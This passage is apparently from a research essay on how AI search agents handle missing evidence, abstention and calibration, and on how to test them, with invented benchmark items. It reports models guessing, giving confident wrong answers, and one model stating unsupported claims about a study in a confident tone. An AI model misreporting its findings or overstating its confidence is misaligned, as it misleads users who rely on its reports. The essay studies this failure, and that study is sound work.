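GPT-5 lacked the evidence for 21% of the questions but seldom abstained when it should have. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best refusal score of the 25 models tested but answered few questions correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that current designs force a trade-off between answering well and abstaining well. Grok-4 is at least a partial counterexample, since it was as accurate as GPT-5 and had four times its refusal score. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the index-hole results suggest that some much newer ones still guess, although in a simpler task.

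When the answer is a list, an agent can also fail by stopping too soon or too late. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 research tasks, many of which require a complete list. One task is to list every country that, according to World Bank data for 2023, had between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. A fully correct answer contains every right item and no wrong ones.

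In the January 2026 results, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent was fully correct on 66% of the tasks and GPT-5 Pro on 65%. The Google agent found all the correct items but added wrong ones on 10% of tasks, found no correct items on another 10%, and gave a partial list on about 14%. With credit for partial lists, it averaged 82%, so a user who checked a few items could easily have mistaken an incomplete list for a complete one.

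Newer models do better. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, reported that Claude Opus 5 was 77% accurate with up to 25 search turns. LLM Stats lists 93.1% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8, but that score may include credit for partial lists.

Two of the failures Gupta and colleagues describe involved missing data. One task asked which major US airports had improved their ranking for on-time arrivals. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that seemed to contain the data, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The Google agent found the same file but kept looking elsewhere and got part of the answer. In a task about goods transport in EU countries, however, the Google agent couldn't find the figures it needed, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly.

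GPT-5 Pro gave up too early, but the user would still have known where to look. The benchmark gives no credit for that, and it marks a claim that no answer exists as fully incorrect, the same as an invented answer. This is reasonable when every task has an answer, but developers who train or select agents by such a score encourage them to guess.

### Searching for an answer that nobody has

Some questions have no answer anywhere, and more searching can make an agent less likely to recognize this. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), the premise is false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or the question is ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

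Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but reduced correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that reduction came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention fell by more than half. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, so for most of the models search improved accuracy far more than it reduced correct abstention.

The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant documents their search returned indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents returned indicated that there was no answer. An agent investigating an institution faces the same imbalance, because institutions seldom publish a page stating that they have not disclosed something.

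GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question when it had just handled several answerable ones in the same conversation, but a series of unanswerable questions did not make it less likely to abstain. A user who asks an agent ten easy questions about an institute and then one that the institute's records can't answer has particular reason to be careful with the last answer.

Two benchmarks from 2025 had already found related weaknesses. Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* reported that training a model to reason step by step can make it worse at abstaining. Xie and colleagues found only a slight effect when they varied how long o4-mini reasoned. Correct abstention fell from 46.6% at the lowest setting to 45.4% at the highest, while the computing cost per correct response almost tripled. *AbsenceBench* gave models a text and a copy with parts removed, and asked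 what was missing. Models did worse at this than at spotting added text. *AbstentionBench* and *AbsenceBench* both tested models that are now more than a year old.

### What reduces guessing, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may abstain. In Xie and colleagues' tests, this raised the average rate of correct abstention for six models with search from 50.2% to 60.2%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%, and having the model first judge whether the question was answerable raised it to 61.5%. Each method also lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

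With the examples, performance rose 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and fell 1.8 points on answerable ones. That is worthwhile when half the questions are unanswerable, as they were here. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a right answer, the method breaks even when about one question in eight is unanswerable. An agent that mostly answers easy questions from a good database might do better without it.

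Xie and colleagues also added ten invented documents per question to the collection, each indicating that the question had no answer. This raised abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the documents ranked too low to reach the models.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. Chandradevan and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which this worked, but training requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Most developers who build on the strongest models don't have that access and can change only the instructions and the tools.

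An explicit message from the search tool worked far better than an instruction for the Qwen3 models and Haiku. But in the experiment, the tool sent the message exactly when the answer was missing, because the experimenters had removed it. A real tool has to detect a failed search from the results alone. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors, with these average results for Qwen3-8B:

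| Detector | Unanswerable questions with a "nothing found" message | Answerable questions with a false message | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 14% | 30% |
| Statistics of the search engine's relevance scores | 27% | 6% | 26% | 30% |
| A small model that rates each passage, strict setting | 33% | 5% | 31% | 31% |
| The same model, looser setting | 54% | 10% | 45% | 30% |
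| A language model as judge | 66% | 31% | 55% | 29% |
| Perfect detection | 100% | 0% | 94% | 30% |

The false messages hardly hurt Qwen3-8B, which was right on only 30% of the answerable questions anyway. They can hurt a better agent much more. With the language model as judge, Haiku received a false message on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 54% to 45%. But it also abstained on 57% of the unanswerable ones, up from 41%. If a correct answer and a correct abstention are equally valuable, this detector is worth using only when there are fewer than about two answerable questions for every unanswerable one.

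Agents that search more also receive more false messages. The experimenters used Qwen3-8B's queries to set the threshold for the first detector in the table, so that at most 5% of answerable questions would trigger a false message. Haiku searched several times as often and received false messages on 12% to 14% of the answerable questions. A developer should therefore set the threshold separately for each agent.

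None of these detectors would help much with Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, since both mostly ignored even a perfect one. For such models, a program could check, after the model has written its answer, whether a retrieved passage supports it. Checking only whether the answer appears in a retrieved passage would be misleading. In the index-hole experiment, that check would have flagged every right answer from memory and passed most of the wrong ones, because about two-thirds of the wrong answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage.

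Song and colleagues built EvidenceLoop, a system that stores each piece of evidence with a label, breaks a proposed answer into separate claims, and has a second agent compare each claim with its source. With DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model, correct answers rose from 20% to 25%, but the good refusal score fell from 18.8% to 18.0%. The refusal score probably fell because EvidenceLoop uses everything it has found to make one last attempt at an answer when it runs out of search rounds without an approved one. To reduce guessing, the system needs to be able to abstain when a check fails.

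## How should an agent report what it could not find?

When an agent abstains, "unknown" may be an honest answer, but the user can't tell from it whether the agent read ten relevant sources or failed to open any. The user needs to know this to decide whether a second search makes sense.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent writes "records show no departure" in a report on the institute's director. The agent could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

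| Statement | What the agent needs | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| "The director did not leave." | Direct evidence, such as a letter the director signed in that role yesterday, or a complete record that covers the whole question | The answer is no |
| "The complete register does not list a departure." | Grounds for calling the register complete, its scope and last update, and a log showing that the agent read all of it | The answer is no, within the register's scope |
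| "I searched these places and found nothing." | The places, the queries and the dates | It depends on how likely a departure was to show up there |
| "I could not open the places where it would be." | A log of the failed attempts, and a reason to expect the record there | Nothing about the departure |

Reports become overconfident when their wording moves up this table without new evidence. For example, "the register, complete to 30 November, lists no departure" may be accurate, but writing "the director has not left" on 4 December claims more than the register supports.

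An agent should also report when it could not open a source, because the user may be able to help. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) distinguishes missing information that the user could supply from missing information that they could not. If someone asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay, and the law requires two years of service, the system should ask how long they have worked for their employer. Improving the search did not teach the small model in Baidya's tests to notice such gaps, and a more elaborate retrieval system raised its hallucination rate from 42.7% to 51.7%. In the director example, a user who subscribes to the newsletter that the agent couldn't open could check it in a minute, but only if the report mentions it.

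### What is wrong with "no evidence"

The phrase "no evidence of a departure" fits at least three of the four statements, and doctors have complained about the same ambiguity in medicine. BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013) reprints an essay by the physician R. S. Braithwaite about the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest". Nobody has run a trial on whether looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths, so by the standards of formal trials, there is no evidence to suggest that it does. Braithwaite found the phrase 3,055 times in MEDLINE, a database of medical literature.

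Braithwaite's main objection is that the phrase sounds precise but can mean that a treatment has no benefit, that the research is inconclusive, or that the benefits and risks are closely balanced. The essay proposes four replacements:

- the evidence is inconclusive, and we don't know what is best;
- the evidence is inconclusive, but experience or other knowledge suggests a particular answer;
- research has proven that there is no benefit;
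- it is a close call, with more risk than benefit for some patients but not for others.

In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* (2021), the blog Astral Codex Ten similarly complains that science writers use "no evidence" both for plausible claims that nobody has checked and for claims known to be false. Its *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* gives an example from the following day, when the *Financial Times* used the phrase for a single study that had failed to show that a new coronavirus variant was less lethal. Forecasters on the site Metaculus lowered their estimate of the chance that it was less lethal from 72% to 63% when the study came out, then raised it to 80%. They treated the study as weak evidence, but someone who read only the headline might have thought it settled the matter.

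An agent can avoid the problem by naming what it read, as in "I found no mention of a departure on the institute's website or in the newsletter." Braithwaite's second replacement is useful when the search is inconclusive but the agent's background knowledge still supports a conclusion. The agent might add that the institute's directors normally serve five years and this one is in the second year. The user can then see how much of the conclusion comes from the search and how much from what the agent already believed.

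### Practices worth borrowing

US intelligence analysts have official rules for expressing uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, ties words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
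| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A reader who knows the scale will attach the same numbers to "likely" as the writer does. An agent should still give the number. The earlier estimate of an 84% chance that the director had not left counts as "very likely", but its range, 69% to 94%, also includes "likely".

The directive distinguishes the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that probability. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and more reading won't change that. An agent that has not yet searched for news of the director might also say 50%, but a single article could raise that to 95%. To keep these separate, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

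This separation has not worked well in practice. According to a 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the confidence levels, and agencies set their own criteria. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and senior officials had trouble understanding what the levels meant. The two measures also overlap. In the paper's invented example, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

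An agent can replace a confidence label with the information the label is meant to summarize. The directive already covers most of this. Under it, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, name important gaps, explain how a judgment depends on its assumptions, and identify what new information would change it. "The November board minutes could overturn this" is more useful than "moderate confidence" because the user then knows what to look for.

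Systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question, offer a model for describing a search. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) is a 16-item checklist for reporting these searches. Reviewers should name every database, register and website they searched, and say whether they contacted experts or manufacturers. They should copy each query exactly as they ran it, state any limits, such as language or period, and give the date of the last search and the number of records from each source. Human reviewers often fall short of this, and even reviews co-written by a librarian had reproducible searches only 64% of the time, according to research that Rethlefsen and colleagues cite.

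An agent's log should already contain most of these details, so a program can attach them to the report. The agent should also save the pages it read as well as its queries, because web search results change from day to day. It should list the sources it could not open, which none of the 16 items requires. A complete log helps a reader notice problems, such as every query being in English when the institute is in Hungary, but it doesn't show that the search was good.

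When the data are too limited to establish an exact number, the agent should report an interval. If the website mentioned three of ten known departures, reporting only "30% coverage" would hide that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. The agent should also say what would narrow the interval, which here is checking more known departures.

### How far to trust an agent's stated confidence

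Developers can print an agent's stated confidence, but that number is often far too high. The usual measure of this problem is calibration error. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test of web browsing, sorts answers into five equal bands of stated confidence. It then finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Suppose an agent gives 80 answers at 90% confidence and gets half of them right, then gives 20 answers at 50% confidence and gets 40% of them right. The gaps are 40 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 points.

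Browsing tests use questions whose answers are hard to find, and early results were poor. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025) tested AI search products in Chinese. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gave agents a fixed collection of documents so different models could use the same search tool.

| Test | System | Right answers | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowseComp-ZH* | DeepSeek (Deep Think) | 8% | 65 |
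| | Grok 3 (Research) | 13% | 39 |
| | Perplexity (Research) | 23% | 53 |
| *BrowseComp-Plus* | gpt-oss-120B, keyword search | 29% | 46 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 35% | 55 |
| | gpt-oss-120B, better search tool | 43% | 40 |
| | GPT-5 | 70% | 9 |

Some of the differences arise because some systems were right more often. A model that gave every answer 90% confidence would have an error of 55 points if it was right 35% of the time, and 20 points if it was right 70% of the time. GPT-5's error of 9 points is well below both, so its stated confidence was better as well as its answers.

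More recent models still vary in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents, running each question three times. The harder condition mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more, its confidence averaged 98 and it was right 81% of the time. At the same threshold, Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged 94 and it was right 89% of the time.

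The six models gave 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more. That share is probably too high, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring lowered it to about 50%. No model abstained, but the test gave no credit for abstaining.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents became more overconfident when they could search the web and less overconfident when they could run code. One likely reason is that faulty code often fails visibly, while a search tool returns plausible pages even when none of them contains the answer.

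*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) also reports worse calibration with search. GPT-5's error rose from 10 to 17 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 8 to 21. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but that can't fully explain GPT-5's error. With search, GPT-5 was right 91% of the time, so claiming certainty about every answer would have produced an error of only 9 points. Either the models were often too unsure of right answers, or the figures contain a mistake.

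An agent's stated confidence can also be too low early in a search and too high later. In one experiment in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 questions in at most six steps each. At each step it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. At the first step its estimates averaged about 49%, but 66% of the runs succeeded. A long search usually meant that the model was struggling, and only two of the 15 runs that reached the sixth step succeeded. Its estimates at that step still averaged about 45%.

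The overall calibration error of 12.5 points hid this pattern, because the early estimates were too low and the late ones too high. Fitting one statistical correction to all the steps reduced the overall error to 2.8 points, but the error at the worst step was still 26 points. Developers who correct an agent's confidence should therefore check short and long searches separately. This matters for gaps in official sources because the agent will often search for a long time and find nothing.

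An agent's stated confidence can help to rank its answers even when it overstates how likely they are to be right. In *BrowseConf* (2025), no model was right more than 53% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence. But answers below 70% were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that the scores are useful for ranking, but that developers must recalibrate them before treating them as probabilities. For example, if past answers at 90–94% were right half the time on similar questions, the agent should report about 50%.

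*DualStake* (2026) asked agents for their confidence after each search and again after the final answer, and the figures given after each search were better calibrated. A developer could record confidence after each search instead of relying on one figure at the end.

Long reports are harder to test because they rarely have a single right answer to compare with. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) gives this as a reason to estimate confidence while the agent is researching and writing. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) compared four ways of estimating confidence in long scientific answers. Only one, generating several answers and measuring how closely they agreed in meaning, was consistently well calibrated. But if every run reads the same incomplete website, the answers may agree because they all lack the same fact.

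A single score for a whole report is also too coarse. While Sánchez was preparing the study, Fable 5 presented accurate tables of the study's results alongside three unsupported claims about its design, all in the same confident tone. This was one incident, but it shows why each important claim needs its own source. Sánchez calls such a source a "receipt" if an outsider can check it against a stored file.

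### One finding, written two ways

Suppose the agent has read the institute's website and an independent newsletter, and neither mentions a departure. An overconfident report might read:

> There is no evidence that the director has left. Official sources confirm that the director remains in post, and a comprehensive search of the trade press found no reports of a departure. Confidence: 97%.

A sound report might read:

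> The director is very likely still in post (about 84%, or 69% to 94% under other reasonable assumptions). If you need the director's signature, I suggest calling the press office first. On 4 December 2026 I read the institute's leadership page, its news archive and this year's issues of an insider newsletter, and found no mention of a departure. If the director had left, I estimate a 30% chance that I would have seen it on the website and a 72% chance that I would have seen it in the newsletter. The 84% assumes even odds before the search and a newsletter that does its own reporting. I could not read the minutes of the November board meeting because the institute has not posted them. They would show whether the board had accepted a resignation by then.

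In the overconfident version, the agent writes that official sources "confirm" that the director is in post, when they only don't mention a departure. In the sound version, it reports that they mention no departure. It also names the newsletter it searched instead of claiming "a comprehensive search of the trade press", which would imply that it had searched many publications.

The two coverage estimates show the user that most of the evidence comes from the newsletter. The date matters because the user may read the report weeks later, and the director could have left by then.

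The overconfident version gives no basis for its 97%, which could just be the model's stated confidence. The sound version shows where its 84% comes from, so a user can adjust it. Someone who has heard a credible rumour and starts with only a 20% belief that the director is still in post should end at about 56%. Someone who knows that the newsletter only rewrites the institute's press releases should lower the 84% to about 60%, because finding no news of a departure in the newsletter then adds almost nothing to finding none on the website.

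In the sound version, the agent also identifies the missing minutes and explains what they would settle, so a user with a contact on the board could ask for them. A user who read the overconfident version would not learn that a decisive document exists.

If the director is still in post, both reports point to the right answer, and the user may prefer the shorter one. The difference shows up only over many reports, so testing needs scoring rules that compare stated probabilities with outcomes.

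### Which caveats to keep

Critics often say that caveats make reports useless because readers skip them or cannot tell what the report concludes, and this is fair criticism of reports that hedge every sentence. In its directive, ODNI tells analysts to put the main message first and not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An agent that answers "it is impossible to say" when it could justify an answer of 84% withholds useful information.

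An agent should report uncertainty only where it could change the reader's decision. Suppose the chance that the director has left is between 6% and 31%, and a call to the press office would settle the matter but take $20 worth of the user's time. The call is worthwhile if the chance that the director has left, multiplied by the cost of being wrong, is more than $20.

| Cost of being wrong | Should the user call? | Does the range matter? |
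|---|---|---|
| Under about $65 | No, even if the chance is 31% | No |
| About $65 to $330 | Depends on the true chance | Yes |
| Over about $330 | Yes, even if the chance is 6% | No |

Someone addressing a Christmas card needs to know only that the recipient is very likely still in post. Someone about to sign a large contract needs to know to call first, whatever the exact range. The range is useful to users whose stakes fall between these. If the agent doesn't know the stakes, it can ask. Alternatively, it can give the probability, name the document that would settle the question, and put the search log in an appendix.

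Generic warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" or "information may be out of date" don't help the user decide what to check, because they apply equally to every finding. If an agent lists the directors of 40 institutes and could not confirm three of them, putting the same warning on every row hides which three. It would be better to mark only those three and say what is missing for each.

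## How could this skill be tested?

In the previous section, the overconfident report and the sound report both conclude that the director is still in post, so a test that graded only conclusions would score them the same. A better test would measure four abilities separately.

| Ability | Example of a failure | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fact | The agent never opens the newsletter that reported the departure | Run the item again and hand the agent the documents |
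| Judging coverage | The agent takes a digest for a full list | Change only what the source covers |
| Deciding what silence means | The agent answers "no" although the register stops in March | Require "yes", "no" or "unknown" |
| Reporting a probability | The agent states 97% but is right 84% of the time | Compare many stated probabilities with outcomes |

A single answer doesn't always show which ability failed. An agent that answers "unknown" may have correctly recognized that a register was incomplete, or it may have missed the page that answered the question.

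### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose the evidence justifies answering "no" on half the items in a test and only "unknown" on the other half. An agent that always answers "no" would get half the items right, as would one that always answers "unknown". Grouping the items into pairs, with one of each kind, exposes both agents because each gets one item in every pair wrong.

| Agent | Accuracy | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs fully right |
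|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unknown" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "no" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Judges each item correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 20% | 64% |

Over-closure is measured here as a share of the "unknown" items, and under-closure is measured as a share of the "no" items. A test should report both, because a more cautious prompt can lower one while raising the other.

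Easy items make accuracy more misleading. In ClosureBench, 384 of the 960 items have the same answer whichever rule applies to missing facts. A program that always applies one rule gets all of those right, plus half of the other 576, for an accuracy of 70%. But Belardinelli and colleagues show that the program fails every scenario in which the answer should change with the rule.

### Pairs that differ only in coverage

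The cleanest way to test whether an agent can judge coverage is to keep the question and the facts the same and change only the description of the source, as CROWN-QA does. If a question about 2024 always came with a list from 2019 as the version with the wrong scope, a model could succeed just by comparing years, so Min and colleagues rejected such items. They used less obvious mismatches, such as a list that covers only part of the period or population.

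A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In one of ClosureBench's extensions, the model sees one source that is complete for certain kinds of fact and another that is partial. It has to answer, name the source it relied on, and state how it treated the missing fact. Mistral Medium 3.5 gave the right answer 92% of the time but got all three parts right only 79% of the time.

Another extension changes the completeness rule during a conversation. In half of the dialogues, the final rule covers fewer kinds of fact but still covers the one in question, so an earlier "no" should stand. Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97% of these cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%. A research agent could make the same mistake when a register narrows its scope but still covers the fact being checked.

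The main weakness of this design is that the agent receives the evidence, often with a note on its coverage, whereas a real agent has to find both. Most of the items also come from templates, so a good score may show only that a model can follow a stated rule.

### A fixed collection with sources removed

A test that includes searching needs a fixed set of documents. On the live web, pages appear and vanish and search rankings change, so two agents tested a month apart face different tasks. Testers also can't be sure that a source is unavailable to an agent.

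*BrowseComp-Plus* uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and 830 hard questions. OpenAI's o3 model was given 1,266 questions with their answers and proposed web pages as evidence. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and marking the passages that supported each clue in the questions. Questions without adequate support were removed. Each remaining question has about six evidence documents, and most of the rest of the collection is misleading pages from Google searches.

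These labels let a tester distinguish errors in finding evidence from errors in reading it. *BrowseComp-Plus* reports that GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when given all the labelled documents for each one, but only 35% when it had to search for them, even with the better search tool. Most of its errors in the search test therefore came from failing to find the evidence.

A tester could also use the labels to create gaps, by deleting a question's evidence documents and running the agent again. Chandradevan and colleagues did this with Wikipedia in their index-hole experiment. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, make several kinds of edit, each with a known right response:

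| Edit to the collection | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add reworded copies of the passage that answers the question | The same answer |
| Add pages that repeat the true answer without support | The same answer |
| Add pages that repeat a false answer | The same answer |
| Change the answer in the original passage | The new answer |
| Remove the answer everywhere | Abstain |

Changing the answer on a page is a good check on whether an agent relies on memory, because an agent that still gives the old answer has not relied on the page. Adding false pages tests whether the agent mistakes copies for confirmation. In experiments, adding eight false copies overturned 58% to 73% of the answers that open models and search agents had got right, even though the original evidence was still in the collection.

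The tester should also run the same questions with the evidence left in. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. If an agent abstains on 40% of questions with deleted evidence and 32% of the unedited ones, the deletion has barely changed its behavior, though the 40% alone might suggest it was being careful.

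Deleting an answer completely is difficult because *BrowseComp-Plus* may contain relevant documents that nobody labelled. Searching for the answer's wording doesn't find them all, because a page can imply an answer without stating it. For example, a list of an author's seven publications shows how many there are without containing the number 7. Yang and colleagues therefore search repeatedly with the question, the answer and the original passage, and hide whatever still contains the answer.

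Larger collections are more realistic, but removing an answer from hundreds of millions of pages would take far more checking than removing it from 100,000. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on *BrowseComp-Plus* questions matched to a separate collection of 553 million documents. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers repeatable searches of two saved portions of the web, with about 87 million and 180 million English pages.

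### Past questions that somebody later settled

Some real gaps close when an archive opens its files, a court releases an exhibit or an auditor publishes a report. A tester can then ask the agent about the gap as of a date before the release, and let it search only what was available then. For example, the tester could set the date to the week before Vox's May 2024 story and ask whether OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees' vested equity. The company's public pages didn't address this, and the answer turned out to be yes.

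The hard part of testing this skill is keeping later information out. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of two search engines on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. For each question, the researchers retrieved about 100 pages supposedly from before the question opened.

| At least one page contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
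|---|---|---|
| Major later information | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had been updated since publication, and others had a sidebar with recent headlines or a false "last updated" date. A page can also leak the answer by what it leaves out. For a question asked in October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, Google returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. In the director example, if a page on the institute's history mentions no departure in 2021, a copy saved in 2026 is much stronger evidence that there was none than a copy saved in 2021.

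Even if a filter removes every page published too late, later knowledge can still affect which old pages a search engine ranks first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google doesn't use its 2022 algorithm when a user asks for results from 2022. The tester should therefore save the pages before the answer comes out and search them with a simple tool that contains no later knowledge. The answer must also have come out after the model's training ended.

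Better filtering can't fix the selection bias in these questions. They include only gaps that somebody later filled, so they probably overrepresent scandals and lawsuits. "Yes" will also be too common among the answers, because it is much easier to prove from a released file that something happened than that nothing did.

### Coverage estimates checked against a matched list

A test can also ask the agent what share of the relevant facts a source contains. The matched lists of police killings provide an answer key, since the official statistics included about 45% of the 2015 deaths in The Counted. The question should ask for the share of deaths in The Counted, not of all police killings, because any estimate of the share of all killings depends on how independent the lists are.

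The tester should also ask about different kinds of death, because the official statistics missed a much larger share of the deaths that didn't involve a firearm. An agent that gives 45% for every kind has found the average but not which deaths are more likely to be missing.

Few matched lists exist, and any matching errors carry over into the answer key. The best-known results are published, so the agent can look them up unless the tester hides them. Questions about the same pair of lists share the same errors, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten questions about separate sources.

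### Recording where the answer key comes from

Outsiders should be able to check a test's answer key, particularly when the key is that no answer is available. The benchmark by Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, is a useful model. Each of its 100 tasks is a table of eight entities, usually companies, and eight questions, which makes 6,400 cells in total. For each cell, the key lists the sources, whether they agree, and which of four levels each source belongs to:

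- T1: official filings and final rules;
- T2: research firms with published methods, and formal statistics;
- T3: reputable media and analysts at investment banks;
- T4: blogs, forums and other informal sources.

For some cells, the right answer is "not available". One is for the profit margin on a line of AI chips that Qualcomm doesn't report separately. The agent gets 1 point for answering "not available" with a reason, half a point for a wide range with a method, and nothing for a precise figure.

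Two people classified 500 failed cells by type of error. Unjustified precision accounted for 22% of failures among the four best models and 38% among the other five. Failing to find a source accounted for only 12% to 14%, so a test that measured only searching would have missed most of the errors.

In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, "not available" means that no authoritative source discloses the figure, so the labels would need changing for a test of gaps in official sources. If a trade journal had obtained Qualcomm's margin from an internal document, an agent that found the story could score zero despite doing what it should. The answer key should record separately whether official sources contain the fact and whether any source does.

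### Scoring the answers

The Brier score measures stated probabilities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better. For an agent that gives an 84% chance that the director has not left:

The director has not left: (0.84 − 1)² = 0.03  
The director has left: (0.84 − 0)² = 0.71

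Suppose that such statements are true 84% of the time. An agent that always states 84% confidence will have an average Brier score of 0.134, and one that always states 97% will average 0.151, where lower is better. The second agent scores better on most items, but its larger penalties on the false statements outweigh that advantage. Detecting this small difference with 80% probability takes about 250 items.

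Stating 50% for every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, a useful baseline. In an experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B scored 0.24 on 93 questions when it read only pages without later information. It scored 0.11 when it read only pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. A tester who didn't know about the leaks might have concluded that the model was good at forecasting.

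The answers themselves need a different scoring rule. Many tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "unknown". Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that an agent then does best by always guessing, since even a 5% chance of a point is better than none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". When Yang and colleagues trained a model on this kind of score, rewarding it for matching the correct answer, its abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

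Taking away points for wrong answers removes this incentive. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. An agent that is 60% sure can expect:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, an agent should abstain when it is less than 75% confident. At 75%, the expected gain (0.75 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 3). In Kalai and colleagues' general formula, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They recommend stating the threshold in the instructions so that every agent knows how much risk to take.

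The threshold changes if a justified "unknown" also earns a point. Suppose an agent thinks the correct answer is "no" with probability p and "unknown" otherwise. Answering "no" is worth 4p − 3 points on average, and answering "unknown" is worth 1 − p. These are equal when p is 80%, so the instructions should give 80% as the threshold instead of 75%.

For coverage estimates, the agent should give a 90% interval, which should contain the true value about nine times in ten. An agent could get a perfect hit rate (which statisticians call interval coverage) by always answering "0% to 100%", so the score should also penalize width. A standard rule for 90% intervals adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which it misses the true value, and lower scores are better. If the true share is 45%, an interval from 11% to 60% scores 49. An interval from 20% to 40% is narrower but misses by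 5 points, so it scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120.

### A proposed test of institutional research

The following test is a proposal that combines the four designs. Each item has a dated question, a fixed collection with a search tool, a list of hidden sources and an answer key. The agent returns:

- an answer of "yes", "no" or "unknown";
- the probability that the event happened;
- the sources it relied on and what each one covers;
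- if the answer is "unknown", the document that would settle the question.

Both sample items concern invented institutes, so no model can remember the answers.

| | Item 1: coverage | Item 2: hidden source |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did Ilse Marten leave as director of the Varda Institute between January and June 2026? | Had Tomas Reyl left as director of the Norrin Institute by 30 June 2026? |
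| Shown in both versions | A ministry register of departing directors, without Marten's name | The institute's website, with no mention of a departure; a report that half of the directors appointed when Reyl was had left by then; records of 30 departures elsewhere, nine of which appeared on the institutes' websites |
| Version A | The register is complete to 30 June | A newsletter story reports that Reyl left in May |
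| Version B | The register is complete to 31 March | The newsletter story is hidden |
| Hidden in both versions | The board's minutes | The board's minutes |
| Key for A | "No" | "Yes" |
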